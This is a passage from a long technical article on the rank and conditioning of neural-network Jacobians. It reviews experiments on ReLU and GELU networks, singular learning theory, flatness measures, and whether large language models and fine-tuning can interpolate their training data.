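|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4,160 | 3,600 | 3,200 | 1,700 | 1,300 |
| 128 | 16,512 | 13,000 | 6,200 | 8,700 | 1,500 |
| 256 | 65,792 | 54,200 | 8,000 | 27,200 | 860 |
| 512 | 262,656 | At most 100,000 | 8,192 to about 10,500 | At most 98,800 | 560 to 659 |

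When the networks first classified nearly all the training images correctly, wider layers had higher ranks, as the counting argument for the hypothesis would suggest. After 500 epochs, the rank of layer 3 was lower at width 512 than at width 64, although the layer had 63 times as many parameters. The wide networks had trained for much longer after fitting the data, since networks of width 512 reached 0.1% error in about 10 epochs and those of width 64 needed at least 188. Most of the loss of rank in wide networks therefore came after they had nearly fitted the data, too late to prevent them from fitting it.

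The activation function matters just as much. In GELU networks of the same size, Lanzillotta and Hofmann could not resolve any exact null space, but they found a similarly large set of nearly null directions. These are not exactly null because an inactive GELU unit still has a small slope, about −7 × 10⁻⁶ at an input of −5, where a ReLU's slope is exactly zero. Such directions would typically count towards the rank at a threshold of a billionth but not at a thousandth. Some GELU directions did fall below a billionth late in training, but no gap in the spectrum marked where the null space began.

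GELU's nearly null directions were flat only over a limited distance. In layer 3, the outputs changed by less than 0.001 when the parameters moved a distance of 1 along any of the sampled directions, but by more than that at a distance of 10.

Other results suggest that the baseline's large null spaces partly reflect its training recipe. Batch normalisation left substantially smaller null spaces at comparable stages of training. In the last three blocks of a fine-tuned ResNet-50, a much larger convolutional network, rarely active channels produced null directions in only one of nine convolutional layers. They made up 0.4% of that layer's parameters. (The full null spaces of these layers are much larger, because the layers have more parameters than equations.)

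### Which of these networks had more parameters than equations?

The baseline network has 67,210 parameters. Fitting the 10,000 images used to measure J means satisfying 100,000 equations, and fitting the full training set means satisfying 600,000, so J cannot have full row rank in either case. Even so, at epoch 500 the network misclassified at most 8 of its 60,000 training images, with a typical error of less than 0.01 per output. The labels of handwritten digits are regular enough that a network can nearly satisfy 600,000 equations with about a ninth as many parameters. Because the baseline has fewer parameters than equations, it does not test a hypothesis about heavily overparameterised networks.

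Some of the other runs come closer. The layer measurements in *Flat oceans* bound the row rank of J, although the paper does not discuss it. The rank of J is at least the largest layer rank and at most the sum of the layer ranks. The table gives the results at epoch 500.

| Width | Images measured | p | N | p/N | Rank of J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 10,000 of the 60,000 training images | 67,210 | 100,000 | 0.67 | Below N by counting |
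| 128 | All 1,000 training images | 67,210 | 10,000 | 6.7 | 10,000, full row rank |
| 256 | 10,000 of the 60,000 training images | 199,946 | 100,000 | 2.0 | At most about 77,000 |
| 512 | All 60,000 training images | 662,026 | 600,000 | 1.1 | At most about 415,000 |
| 512 | 10,000 of the 60,000 training images | 662,026 | 100,000 | 6.6 | Unresolved |

The network trained on 1,000 images gives the clearest support for the hypothesis. Layers 2 and 3 each had 6,512 null directions out of 16,512, and so had rank 10,000. Either layer alone could therefore produce any small change in all 10,000 training outputs. This result comes from a single run with a threshold of a billionth, so it supports full row rank but provides little evidence about conditioning.

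The networks of width 256 and 512 are counterexamples, though only at low ratios of parameters to equations. At width 256, the first layer can contribute at most 65,792 to the rank of J and the output layer at most 2,570. Adding about 8,000 for layer 2 and 860 for layer 3 gives about 77,000, well short of the 100,000 needed for full rank. At width 512, about 94% of the second layer's directions were null on the full training set. Even if every other layer had the highest possible rank, J would miss at least 185,000 of the 600,000 output directions.

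ReLU networks violate version 1 of the hypothesis in regions of weight space with positive volume, but those regions are usually far too small to matter at a random initialisation. Training moved these networks into such regions when the missing rank came from dead or rarely active units. The violation then fills a region around the trained weights, because the units stay dead or rarely active under any sufficiently small change to the weights.

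Training data also affected the rank. Lanzillotta and Hofmann compared the network trained on all 60,000 images with the one trained on only 1,000 of them, measuring both on those 1,000 images. The network trained on all 60,000 had substantially larger null spaces in its hidden layers. The architecture, p and N were the same in both measurements, so the rank of a hidden layer also depended on the parameters found in training.

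### A few strong directions and many weak ones

Oymak, Fabian and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization Guarantees for Neural Networks via Harnessing the Low-rank Structure*, computed singular values for a clearly overparameterised network. They trained ResNet20, a small residual network, on 9,999 CIFAR-10 images of cars, aeroplanes and birds, using squared loss and no batch normalisation. The network has about 270,000 parameters for N = 29,997 equations, or 9 parameters per equation.

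J had tens of large singular values both before and after training, and the rest were small. Clusters of similar images produce this pattern. If the training set consisted of exact copies of c different images, J would have rank at most kc, and its large singular values would grow as the square root of the number of copies. Real images in a cluster differ slightly, which turns the zero singular values into small positive ones.

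Oymak and colleagues then measured how much of the label vector lay along the 50 strongest output directions. The table shows their figures squared, so each is a share of the vector's squared length.

| Labels and optimiser | Initial J | Final J |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, stochastic gradient descent | 52% | 97% |
| True labels, Adam | 49% | 99% |
| Half the labels wrong, stochastic gradient descent | 34% | 56% |

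All these shares are far above the roughly 0.2% of its squared length that a random vector would have in 50 of 29,997 directions, but this comparison is too generous. The labels are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other two, so they average one third, and this constant part makes up a third of their squared length. A network can usually fit it easily by shifting all its outputs together. With half the labels wrong, the initial share of 34% is barely more than that third.

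After training with true labels, the strong directions contained nearly all of the label vector. Wrong labels fell mostly along the weak directions, which gradient descent fits slowly, but the separation was incomplete. When half the labels are wrong, the constant part of the label vector and the remaining link between image and class together make up 37.5% of its squared length. The strong directions ended up containing 56%, so they had apparently aligned with some of the wrong labels too.

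The experiment provides good evidence against version 4 of the hypothesis, since a J with a condition number near 1 has no strong and weak directions. It doesn't settle whether the smallest singular value was zero. Oymak and colleagues note that the smallest eigenvalue of K can be tiny or even zero in practice, and they designed their theory to work without a lower bound on it. Their theorem guarantees fast training only along the strong directions, which is enough if the labels mostly lie there. (The same split leads to a bound on test error.)

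### The derivative of the final parameters

A third kind of Jacobian describes how the trained parameters depend on their starting values. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, computed this p-by-p matrix by differentiating through an entire training run. Their network had 4,810 parameters and one hidden layer of 64 units, and they trained it for 25 epochs on a small dataset of 8-by-8-pixel digits.

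About 3,000 of the 4,810 singular values were extremely close to 1, meaning that training left small changes to the starting point almost unaltered in those directions. Training amplified such changes in about 500 other directions and reduced them in about 750.

A linear model shows how this matrix is related to J. Under gradient flow for a time t with squared loss, a change to the starting point along a direction with singular value σ in J is multiplied by e^(−σ²t). This factor is exactly 1 when σ is zero and nearly 1 when σ²t is much smaller than 1. Counting the matrix's singular values near 1 is therefore like measuring a numerical null space of J whose threshold depends on the length of training. Finding that most of them are "close to one" does not show that J is well conditioned, because these values correspond to small or zero singular values in J.

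Belrose and Scherlis also measured J itself at a random initialisation, using log-probabilities as outputs. On the digit test images, 597 parameter directions were nearly null, and they overlapped strongly with the directions that training had left unchanged. On images of random noise, only 65 were nearly null. These 65 exist because adding the same amount to all ten class scores doesn't change the probabilities, and the network can do this through the output weights of each of its 64 hidden units and through the output offsets. The other 532 directions depend on the digit images. A pixel that is blank in every image has 64 weights that never affect the output, so eight such pixels would account for 512 of the 532.

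Changing the trained parameters along the directions that training left unaltered had almost no effect on predictions for test digits, but it did affect those for random noise and for digits with inverted colours. Shuffling the training labels left these directions largely the same, while replacing the images with noise made nearly all of them disappear. So the null and nearly null directions came mainly from the regularity of the images. The dataset has about 1,800 images with ten outputs each, which gives more equations than the network has parameters, so this experiment can't test full row rank either.

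Belrose and Scherlis found a similar spectrum in LeNet-5, a convolutional network with 61,706 parameters, trained on MNIST. Computing the singular values took hundreds of processor-days.

### Rank, numerical rank and condition number

The evidence on exact rank is mixed. A ReLU network with 6.7 parameters per equation had full row rank after training, but two others, with 1.1 and 2.0, did not. Both had trained long after fitting nearly all their data, and both had lost rank because of inactive units. Units with smooth activations such as GELU do not become inactive in the same exact sense. No loss of row rank was measured here in a network with many times more parameters than equations, but these measurements do not show that such networks generally keep full row rank.

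Numerical rank is usually far lower than exact rank at any threshold high enough to matter for training. Most directions in these networks have singular values so small that gradient descent hardly moves the parameters along them in a practical number of steps.

The condition number is large in every trained network whose spectrum these researchers describe, which rules out version 4 for ordinary image data. Versions 2 and 3 need a lower bound on the smallest singular value, and the measurements provide little information about it. For the network trained on 1,000 images, they show only that layers 2 and 3 each have a condition number below a billion. If it were close to a billion, plain gradient descent would need on the order of 10¹⁸ steps to remove the error along the weakest direction.

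## Can a lower-rank Jacobian go with better generalisation?

When the Jacobian J has full row rank, the network can easily fit any labels, including wrong ones. Some researchers therefore suspect that networks generalise well when J has lost rank. On this view, a network that depends on fewer independent combinations of its parameters has learned a simpler function.

The most developed version is singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe and collaborators have built over about two decades.

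### Rank and the volume of low-loss parameters

Bayesian learning makes predictions by taking a weighted average over all parameter settings. Each setting's weight is proportional to its starting weight, the prior, multiplied by e^(−nL), where L is the setting's average loss on the n training examples. The loss here is the negative log-probability of the labels, which amounts to squared loss if the noise is Gaussian. A setting whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n keeps almost none of its weight, so the total weight around a solution depends on how many nearby settings have a loss within about 1/n of the minimum.

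Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings near a solution whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss. As ε goes to zero, V(ε) shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) defines λ as the limit of ε · d ln V/dε.

The link to J is simple if J has the same rank r at every setting near a perfect fit. The training outputs then depend on only r combinations of the parameters, and the other p − r directions are free. Moving a distance z along a direction with singular value σ raises the squared loss by about ½σ²z², so the loss stays below ε as long as z is below √(2ε)/σ. Each of the r constrained directions contributes a factor proportional to √ε, which gives

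V(ε) ≈ constant × ε^(r/2) / (σ₁σ₂…σ_r),

and so λ = r/2. Making ε a hundred times smaller divides the volume by 10¹⁰ if r is 10, but only by 10⁸ if r is 8. Solutions of lower rank therefore keep more volume as the tolerance tightens. At the other extreme, as *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes, λ is p/2 when the Hessian has full rank.

The relation λ = r/2 can fail where the rank changes or the loss is flatter than a quadratic. For example, the loss w⁴ has a second derivative of zero at its minimum, but λ is ¼. In the θ₁θ₂ model, J is zero where the two lines of perfect fits cross, but λ is ½. V(ε) also gains a factor of ln(1/ε) there, which the general formula in *Almost Bayesian* (2025) allows for. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) proves that the Hessian's rank at a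 local minimum is never more than 2λ. A low λ therefore guarantees a low rank, but the converse does not hold.

Their theorem, like most of singular learning theory, concerns the population loss, which is the average loss over the whole data distribution. The matching notion of rank is therefore the functional dimension, which is the largest rank J can have on any finite set of inputs with the parameters held fixed. For a network with one output, this is the number of derivatives ∂f/∂θᵢ that are linearly independent as functions of the input.

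If J has full row rank, every perfect fit has λ = N/2 on the training loss, so λ cannot distinguish good fits from bad ones. Their volumes differ only through the product of J's singular values, and are larger where those singular values are small.

### What Bayesian learning prefers

For large n, the negative logarithm of the weight around a solution is about nL + λ ln n, where L is now the solution's population loss above the minimum. Suppose one solution has no excess loss and λ = 50, while another has an excess loss of 0.01 and λ = 20. With 1,000 examples, the sums are 345 and 148, so nearly all the weight is on the higher-loss solution. The solution with no excess loss has the greater weight only above about 31,000 examples. Among solutions with no excess loss, the most degenerate ones, with the smallest λ, gain a growing share of the weight as n increases, according to *Math for AI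 safety* (2026).

The same coefficient determines the expected error of Bayesian predictions. Measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted distributions, this error is about λ/n. A classical model without free directions has λ = p/2, so 2λ acts as an effective number of parameters. With p = 10,000 and n = 100,000, the error is about 0.05 for a classical model and 0.001 for a solution with λ = 100.

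Hoogland's essay *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* concludes that "overparameterised" models are not really overparameterised. This is partly a matter of terminology, since p can exceed N whatever λ is. But the essay also makes a substantive claim that free directions differ between solutions, so learning can change how many effective parameters the model uses. Symmetries of the architecture, such as the rescaling of ReLU units, cannot produce this difference because every solution has them. Hoogland points to degeneracies that only some solutions have. For instance, if a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights have no effect.

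Nobody has shown that these results carry over to gradient descent, and Hoogland calls this the biggest source of doubt. In the AXRP podcast episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician, explains that the theorems give the error of predictions averaged over the Bayesian weights, whereas engineers care about the test error of one network from one training run. The basic theory also assumes that some parameter setting reproduces the true distribution exactly, and its formulas hold only as n grows with the model fixed.

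There are some reasons to expect a resemblance. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* explains that the noise in stochastic gradient descent is stronger along sharper directions, which pushes training towards wide, high-volume regions. Murfet also points to networks without nonlinearities, which, when they start from small weights, tend to fit the data with matrices of rank one, then two, and so on. But volume was a poor guide in the linear classifiers that Chen and El Alaoui analysed, where gradient descent found far better fits than the typical perfect classifier.

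Measuring λ is also difficult. Murfet reports that a sampling method that needs little compute gave fairly accurate estimates for linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where theorists know the exact value. Ordinary networks have no known value to check the estimate against, and Murfet trusts changes in the estimate during training more than its absolute size.

### How discarding information lowers the rank

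One proposed reason why simple solutions have a low-rank Jacobian is that the network discards information about its inputs. Suppose a hidden layer gives exactly the same activations for 100 training inputs. The derivatives of the output with respect to the weights after that layer are then identical for all 100, so the corresponding rows of J can differ only in the entries for earlier weights. If there are 50 earlier weights, the 100 rows have rank at most 51. Inactive ReLU units can lower the rank further by setting derivatives for earlier weights to zero.

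A network that fits its training data perfectly can discard the differences between two inputs only if they have the same label, because inputs with identical activations get identical outputs. A network trained on true labels could give identical activations to many photographs of cats, but with random labels it must give most of those photographs different outputs. This would explain why regular data allow a lower rank than random labels do.

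The argument is close to circular, though. Saying that a layer no longer distinguishes certain inputs is almost the same as saying that certain derivatives coincide, so "information loss" may just be another name for low rank. Low rank also doesn't imply that the model fails to distinguish inputs. The model θ₁θ₂x has a J of rank 1 for the inputs 1 and 2, but its outputs for them differ unless θ₁θ₂ is zero.

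Bushnaq and colleagues list three more specific causes. The first two are linear dependence among a layer's activations and linear dependence among the gradients that reach it from later layers. These resemble the unused features and ignored units in *Flat oceans*. The third is that several ReLU units are active on exactly the same examples. On the training set, those units then act together like a small linear layer, so the weights on either side can change in ways that cancel out.

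### How many examples does a function need?

*Linear Stability Hypothesis and Rank Stratification for Nonlinear Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) makes the strongest experimental case for low rank. Many parameter settings can produce the same function, and their functional dimensions can differ. The function's model rank is the lowest of these dimensions. Rank stratification sorts all the functions a model can express by model rank.

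The model θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + θ₂θ₃x₂ has parameter derivatives 1, x₁, θ₃x₂ and θ₂x₂. If θ₂ and θ₃ are both zero, the last two vanish and the functional dimension is 2; otherwise it is 3. The function 1 + x₁ therefore has model rank 2, and any function that uses x₂ has model rank 3. Starting from parameters of about 0.0001, gradient descent recovered 1 + x₁ from two examples, while an ordinary linear model of the same functions needed three.

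Zhang and colleagues explain this by replacing the model with its linear approximation around a perfect fit. They call the fit linearly stable if no other function in the approximation fits the training data. This happens exactly when the rank of J equals the functional dimension, which means that, to first order, any parameter change that alters the function elsewhere also alters a training output. For models that are analytic in their parameters, they prove that a target function becomes linearly stable for almost every dataset once n reaches the target's model rank. They hypothesise, but have not proved, that training favours linearly stable fits.

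The researchers tested this by filling in missing entries of a 4-by-4 matrix, using a product of two 4-by-4 matrices with 32 parameters in total. Targets of matrix rank 1, 2, 3 and 4 have model ranks of 7, 12, 15 and 16. In each case, the test error dropped almost to zero when the number of observed entries reached the model rank. When the researchers ordered the entries so that J reached rank 7 later, the model also recovered a rank-one target later.

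Low-rank solutions did not always predict well. When the target had full rank, training on 7, 12 and 15 entries reliably produced matrices of rank 1, 2 and 3. These were the simplest matrices that fitted the data, but they did not match the target.

For networks with one hidden layer of tanh units, the model rank of a function depends on how many units it needs, and adding more units does not raise it. Model rank also depends heavily on the architecture. A function that a convolutional network with a single 3-by-3 filter can compute on MNIST images has model rank 685 in a convolutional network, but 530,660 in a fully connected one. In a small experiment with five-dimensional inputs, the target had model rank 7 in a convolutional network and 21 in a fully connected network. The largest versions had 700 and 2,100 parameters, respectively. The networks needed more training samples to recover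 the target than its model rank, but the number was much closer to the model rank than to the parameter count.

These are small problems with noiseless labels and a target that a small model can express exactly. Recovery also depended on very small starting weights, although larger ones worked with extra data.

### Low-rank layers and low-rank features

Other evidence for a low-rank bias concerns different matrices. El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks*, study the weight matrices of networks that fit labels of +1 and −1 exactly with the smallest possible parameters. They call a network stable if replacing one training example barely changes its predictions, a property that implies good generalisation under mild assumptions. (This is unrelated to linear stability.)

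El Harzli and colleagues prove that the whole network is stable if its early layers are stable and the next layer has a weight matrix close to rank one. Such a layer reduces each input to a single number. Because the parameters are as small as possible, this number cannot be too close to zero, or the later layers would need large weights to bring the output up to 1. This limits how much the later layers' behaviour can change when one example changes. They also construct a network with stable early layers that is unstable because no low-rank layer follows them. The theorem assumes that the early layers are stable, and its error bound can grow exponentially with depth.

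A layer of exactly rank one does affect J. It reduces each example to a single number, and in a ReLU network without offsets, the output is proportional to that number, with one constant for positive values and another for negative values. To fit the labels exactly, all training examples with the label +1 must then have the same number, and so must those with −1. The derivatives with respect to all later weights are therefore the same within each class, so the columns of J for those weights have rank at most 2. J can still have full row rank because of the columns for earlier weights.

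In *Rank Diminishing in Deep Neural Networks*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues measured the rank of the input-output Jacobian, with a late layer's features as the output. The rank cannot increase with depth, because the chain rule makes the Jacobian a product of one matrix per layer, and a product never has a higher rank than any of its factors. In networks trained on ImageNet, the rank fell quickly. For ResNet-50, 131 directions in the 2,048-dimensional final feature space were enough to preserve 95% of the network's accuracy.

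The low rank also meant that the network's confidence in some classes was a linear combination of its confidence in a few others, sometimes unrelated ones. Feng and colleagues expect this to hurt performance on new kinds of data. The finding does not apply to J, which can have full row rank even when the input-output Jacobian has rank 1.

### Does flatness predict test error?

Researchers have measured flatness more often than rank, usually by the trace or the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. At a perfect fit with squared loss, the trace is the sum of the squared singular values of J, up to a constant factor. It therefore measures the size of J rather than its rank, and a minimum can be flat even where J has full row rank, provided the singular values are small.

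Flatness in this sense can differ between parameter settings that give the same function. An example is the model a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂ with training inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). When all four parameters are 1, K is diagonal with both entries equal to 2, so its trace is 4 and J has a condition number of 1. Multiplying b₁ by 10 and dividing a₁ by 10 leaves the function unchanged and the rank of J at 2, but raises the trace to about 102 and the condition number to about 7. Therefore, neither the trace of K nor the conditioning of J at a perfect fit can by itself determine how well the fit generalises.

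Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, show that flatness can still guarantee generalisation under some conditions, despite this objection. They study networks with one hidden layer of ReLU or similar units and Gaussian inputs, where the label depends on only a few directions of the input. Rescaling can make any perfect fit flatter, but only to a limited extent. If the hidden weights of a ReLU network are badly aligned with the directions that determine the label, the trace stays at least about √n times its minimum among perfect fits to n examples, or 100 times for 10,000 examples. Every fit whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum generalises if label noise is low, the target is a sum of functions that each depend on a single direction, and the network can approximate the target well.

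So the flattest fits are good in this setting, but a moderately flat fit can be good or bad. Earlier researchers constructed cases where even the flattest fits fail, which Vardhan and colleagues attribute to special discrete inputs and, in one case, to an artificial loss function.

*Flatness After All?* (Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron, 2025) reports better results with soft rank, a measure closer to rank. Soft rank is the sum of h/(h + a) over the eigenvalues h of the Hessian, where a is the strength of the weight decay. Eigenvalues much larger than a each add almost 1 to the sum, and much smaller ones add almost 0. The experiments replaced the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which combines J with the uncertainty in the network's predictions.

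They trained three small architectures on 5,000 to 20,000 images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and compared each measure with the gap between training and test loss. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The last column converts τ to the share of network pairs that the measure orders correctly, ignoring ties.

| Measure on the training data | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the right order |
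|---|---|---|
| Soft rank | 0.84 | 92% |
| Trace | 0.28 | 64% |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.08 | 54% |

This is good evidence that the number of strong directions matters more than how strong they are. But weight decay may explain part of the correlation, because it differed between the networks, appears in the formula for soft rank and also affects overfitting. The correlation also weakened as the networks overfitted more, and interpolating networks are the extreme case. Shoham and colleagues explain that an overfitted network is almost certain about its training labels, so the training data can no longer be used to estimate how often it is confidently wrong.

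According to Muta and Imaizumi, the evidence linking the learning coefficient λ to test error outside Bayesian learning had been purely empirical. They supply a partial theory, in which at most (1 + C/(τ − ρ))^(2λ) functions are needed to approximate, to within τ, every loss function that a small neighbourhood of the best solution can produce. Here C and ρ are positive constants. Fewer distinct functions mean less room to overfit, and p does not appear explicitly in the bound. However, the bound holds only for τ above ρ, near the best solution, and for analytic losses, which excludes ReLU networks.

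### Do the two pictures conflict?

J can have full row rank only if the functional dimension is at least N. Filling in a 4-by-4 matrix shows the possible cases. The table is for well-placed entries and the lowest-rank factors that give each fitted matrix.

| Rank of fitted matrix | Functional dimension | Observed entries, N | Rank of J | Full row rank? | Do the data fix the other entries, to first order? |
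|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 12 | 7 | No | Yes |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 16 | 7 | 7 | Yes | No |

With 7 observed entries, the Jacobian J can have full row rank at the lowest possible complexity, and Zhang and colleagues measured its rank as 7 both on the observed entries and on the whole matrix. With 12 entries and a rank-one fit, full row rank and lowest complexity conflict. The fit generalises because 12 equations are more than enough to determine its 7 effective parameters, but J can't have full row rank when there are more equations than effective parameters.

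Version 1 of the well-conditioning hypothesis is consistent with this case, because it allows exceptions of zero volume, and factors of exactly rank one are such an exception. Training also gets close to these factors without reaching them. In the four-parameter model, θ₂ and θ₃ ended at around 0.001 instead of zero. But version 3 requires the smallest singular value to stay well above zero along the whole path, so it fails when training approaches a rank-deficient fit. These experiments also begin with parameters near zero, where J in the matrix model is almost zero. This small start makes J badly conditioned, but it also lets training find the simple solution.

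The error formula of singular learning theory leads to a similar conflict. For a network with one output, if J had full row rank at parameters that give the true function, the functional dimension would be at least n. Then λ would be at least n/2, and the predicted error λ/n would be at least ½. For Gaussian noise, this means an excess squared error at least as large as the noise variance. The formula is reliable only when n is much larger than λ, which rules out full row rank at the true function.

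When the labels are noisy, the true function no longer fits the data exactly, and by Sard's theorem J in a smooth network almost always has full row rank at a perfect fit. If the 12 observed entries of a rank-one matrix each contain a little random noise, no rank-one matrix fits them, and any perfect fit has a J of rank 12. Exact rank then cannot distinguish the fits that generalise well from those that don't.

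A Jacobian J with full row rank can still have few strong directions. Bushnaq and colleagues propose measuring the learning coefficient λ at a chosen loss tolerance ε instead of in the limit, and treating 2λ(ε) as the effective parameter count. Suppose J has 50 singular values of 1 and 950 of 0.001, and the parameters can move by up to 1 either way along each direction. Moving the full distance along all 950 weak directions raises the loss by less than 0.0005, so at a tolerance of 0.01 those directions are effectively unconstrained and the count is about 50. At a tolerance of one billionth, the count is 1,000. This J has full row rank and a condition number of 1,000, and its spectrum resembles the one Oymak and colleagues found in ResNet20, with few strong directions.

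## Do large language models interpolate, and does the hypothesis apply to them?

A language model can have hundreds of billions of parameters and still not be overparameterised, because it trains on even more tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model predicts each token in a text from the ones before it. It gives a score to each of the k tokens in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

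### How many equations does a language model have?

Fitting a training token only requires the model to give it a probability close to 1, so n tokens give at least n equations. If each of the k scores had a target, there would be nk equations, and k is often above 100,000. The counts below use the minimum, N = n, which favours the hypothesis.

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of training compute, about 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its J has at least 20 rows for every column, so the rank of J is at most 5% of N at any parameter setting.

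That ratio is now mostly of historical interest. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers train small models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) collected the ratios of 257 models from their developers' reports, and *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) gives the token count for OLMo 3, an open model from 2025.

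| Model | Tokens per parameter | Parameters per equation, at most |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and Gopher | 1 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 20 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | about 1,900 | 0.0005 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | about 860 | 0.001 |
| Median, below 1 billion | 6,800 | 0.0001 |
| Median, 1 to 10 billion | 1,040 | 0.001 |
| Median, 10 to 100 billion | 210 | 0.005 |

The medians are for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction, and their median is 1,640 tokens per active parameter. But the total number of parameters is what matters for the rank of J, since every parameter has a column. Moonshot's Kimi K2, an open-weight model released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them per token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. It therefore had about 480 training tokens per active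 parameter but only about 15 per parameter in total, which is still far too many for J to have full row rank.

Some of these token counts include repeated text, which adds no equations. Four passes over the same text would reduce the median of 210 tokens per parameter to about 50 distinct tokens per parameter, which would not change the conclusion.

Therefore, none of the four versions of the hypothesis can hold for a model's whole pretraining set. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* notes that double descent is generally absent from scaling studies of language models. The count may also explain this, since most of those models were probably too small relative to their data to get near the interpolation threshold.

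### Why pretraining loss stays above zero

More parameters would not always bring the training loss to zero, because the same context can have several continuations. Suppose a context appears four times in the training text, followed three times by one token and once by another. The network gives the same probabilities each time, so its average loss on those four tokens is lowest when the probabilities are ¾ and ¼. That loss is 0.56 nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms). Raising the first probability to 1 would make the loss on the other token infinite.

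Most long contexts occur only once, so a large enough network could memorise what follows them. In a single pass over the data, however, the loss on each token is recorded before the network has trained on it. The training loss is therefore effectively a test loss, and its lowest possible average is the entropy of text, the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates the loss of several training methods to unlimited data and finds limits between 1.89 and 1.96 nats. If these limits are close to the entropy, a perfect predictor would give the correct token a typical probability of about 15%. The extrapolation is noisy, and the values depend on how the text is split into tokens.

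Language models memorise individual passages. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that larger models fit their training data more closely, with the average loss moving towards the loss on memorised passages. The models are still far from interpolating the whole dataset.

There is also some direct evidence that a model in pretraining does not adjust its outputs independently of one another. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (Mircea, Chakraborty et al., 2025) found that the loss falls quickly at first, then its decline abruptly slows. The paper attributes the slowdown to systematically opposed gradients from different examples, so that improving one set of predictions worsens another. Larger models reached a lower loss before slowing down and improved faster afterwards.

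An example's gradient combines its rows of J with its current errors, so opposed gradients don't necessarily mean that J is poorly conditioned. If a context has two equally common continuations and the model already gives each a probability of ½, the two gradients cancel exactly, however well conditioned J is. Opposed gradients could come from such conflicts between labels, from too few parameters or from both.

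### Does fine-tuning interpolate?

Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose, and here p can greatly exceed the number of tokens. For example, 1,000 questions with 200-token answers give 200,000 equations, so a model with 7 billion parameters has 35,000 parameters per equation. Such a model can usually drive its training loss close to zero if it makes enough passes, provided the same question never has two different answers. (Counting every score in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would instead give 20 billion equations, more than the number of parameters.)

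Fine-tuning starts from weights that already work fairly well, so it may need only small parameter changes, and J may hardly change. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues tested this in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2023). They compared ordinary fine-tuning with predictions from the tangent kernel at the pretrained weights, on 14 language tasks with few labelled examples. When they phrased a task as filling in a missing word, which the model had learned to do in pretraining, fine-tuning often behaved as it would in the kernel regime.

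The kernel description has exceptions, and a few dozen examples are much easier to fit than the large datasets that developers use to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Where the description does hold, version 3 of the hypothesis largely reduces to a question about J at the pretrained weights. Answering it for a small dataset would take little compute. With 32 examples and two possible answers, K is at most a 64-by-64 matrix, and a laptop can compute its eigenvalues once the gradients are available. But Malladi and colleagues studied whether the kernel predicts the result of fine-tuning, not how well conditioned it is.

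Good results from fine-tuning don't require full row rank. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta restricted the fine-tuning of a pretrained model to a random 200-dimensional subspace of its parameters. The model still reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning at recognising paraphrases, a task with about 3,700 training pairs. The Jacobian for the 200 adjustable numbers has rank at most 200, too low for full row rank on that many pairs. As with the handwritten digits in *Flat oceans*, the labels were regular enough for a model to do well with far fewer adjustable numbers than equations.

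Low-rank adapters are the most common way to fine-tune with fewer parameters. The original weight matrix W stays fixed, and training adjusts two thin matrices whose product BA is added to it. For a W of 4,096 by 4,096 and an adapter of rank 8, this replaces 16.8 million adjustable parameters with 65,536. Adapters on two such matrices in each of 32 layers have about 4.2 million parameters. That is 21 parameters per equation for the 200,000 answer tokens above. A dataset of 10 million tokens would have only 0.4 per equation, too few for full row rank.

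The usual initialisation halves the number of useful parameters again. B starts at zero so that the adapter has no effect at first, and while B is zero, changing A has no effect either. Only the columns of J for B are then nonzero, which leaves about 10 useful parameters per equation in the smaller example.

In *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima* (2024), Jang, Lee and Ryu proved that in the kernel regime, an adapter rank of the order of √N is enough to rule out bad local minima. With N = 200,000 equations, √N is about 450, far above the rank of 8 in the example. A rank that small may still work, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

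Continued pretraining on specialised text may look like fine-tuning but have too many equations to interpolate. Kim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, which gives more equations than parameters. Making several passes and averaging eight such models gave 40.6% average accuracy on three mathematics tests, against 39.2% for one standard pass over 73 billion tokens, a gain that does not depend on interpolation.

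### Many passes over scarce text

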